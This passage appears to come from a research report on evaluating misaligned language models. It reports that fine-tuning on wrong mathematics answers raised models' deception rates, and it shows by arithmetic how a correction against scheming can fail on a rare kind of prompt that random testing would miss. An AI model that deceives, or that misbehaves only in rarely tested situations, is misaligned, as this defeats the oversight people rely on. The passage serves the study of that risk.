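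Domingues and colleagues show that a single average can be a poor measure of deception. They measured eight types of misbehaviour in 104 combinations of model and training data. The rate of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in hostility to humans but only 28 per cent of the variation in deception. Training on one set of wrong mathematics answers produced no misaligned answers to those questions, yet on average it moved models 31 per cent of the way from their original rate of deception to the maximum. A model that originally deceived in half of the test cases would then deceive in about 65 per cent.

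A low average can also hide a kind of situation where the correction failed, as it might have in the anti-scheming tests, and random testing may miss it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of its answers to every kind of prompt, and a correction works everywhere except on one kind that makes up 1 in 1,000 prompts. The overall rate falls from 20 to 0.02 per cent, but the rate for that kind stays at 20 per cent. A random sample of 44 prompts has about a 4 per cent chance of including even one such prompt. Testers would need to check about 15,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the model misbehave at least once.
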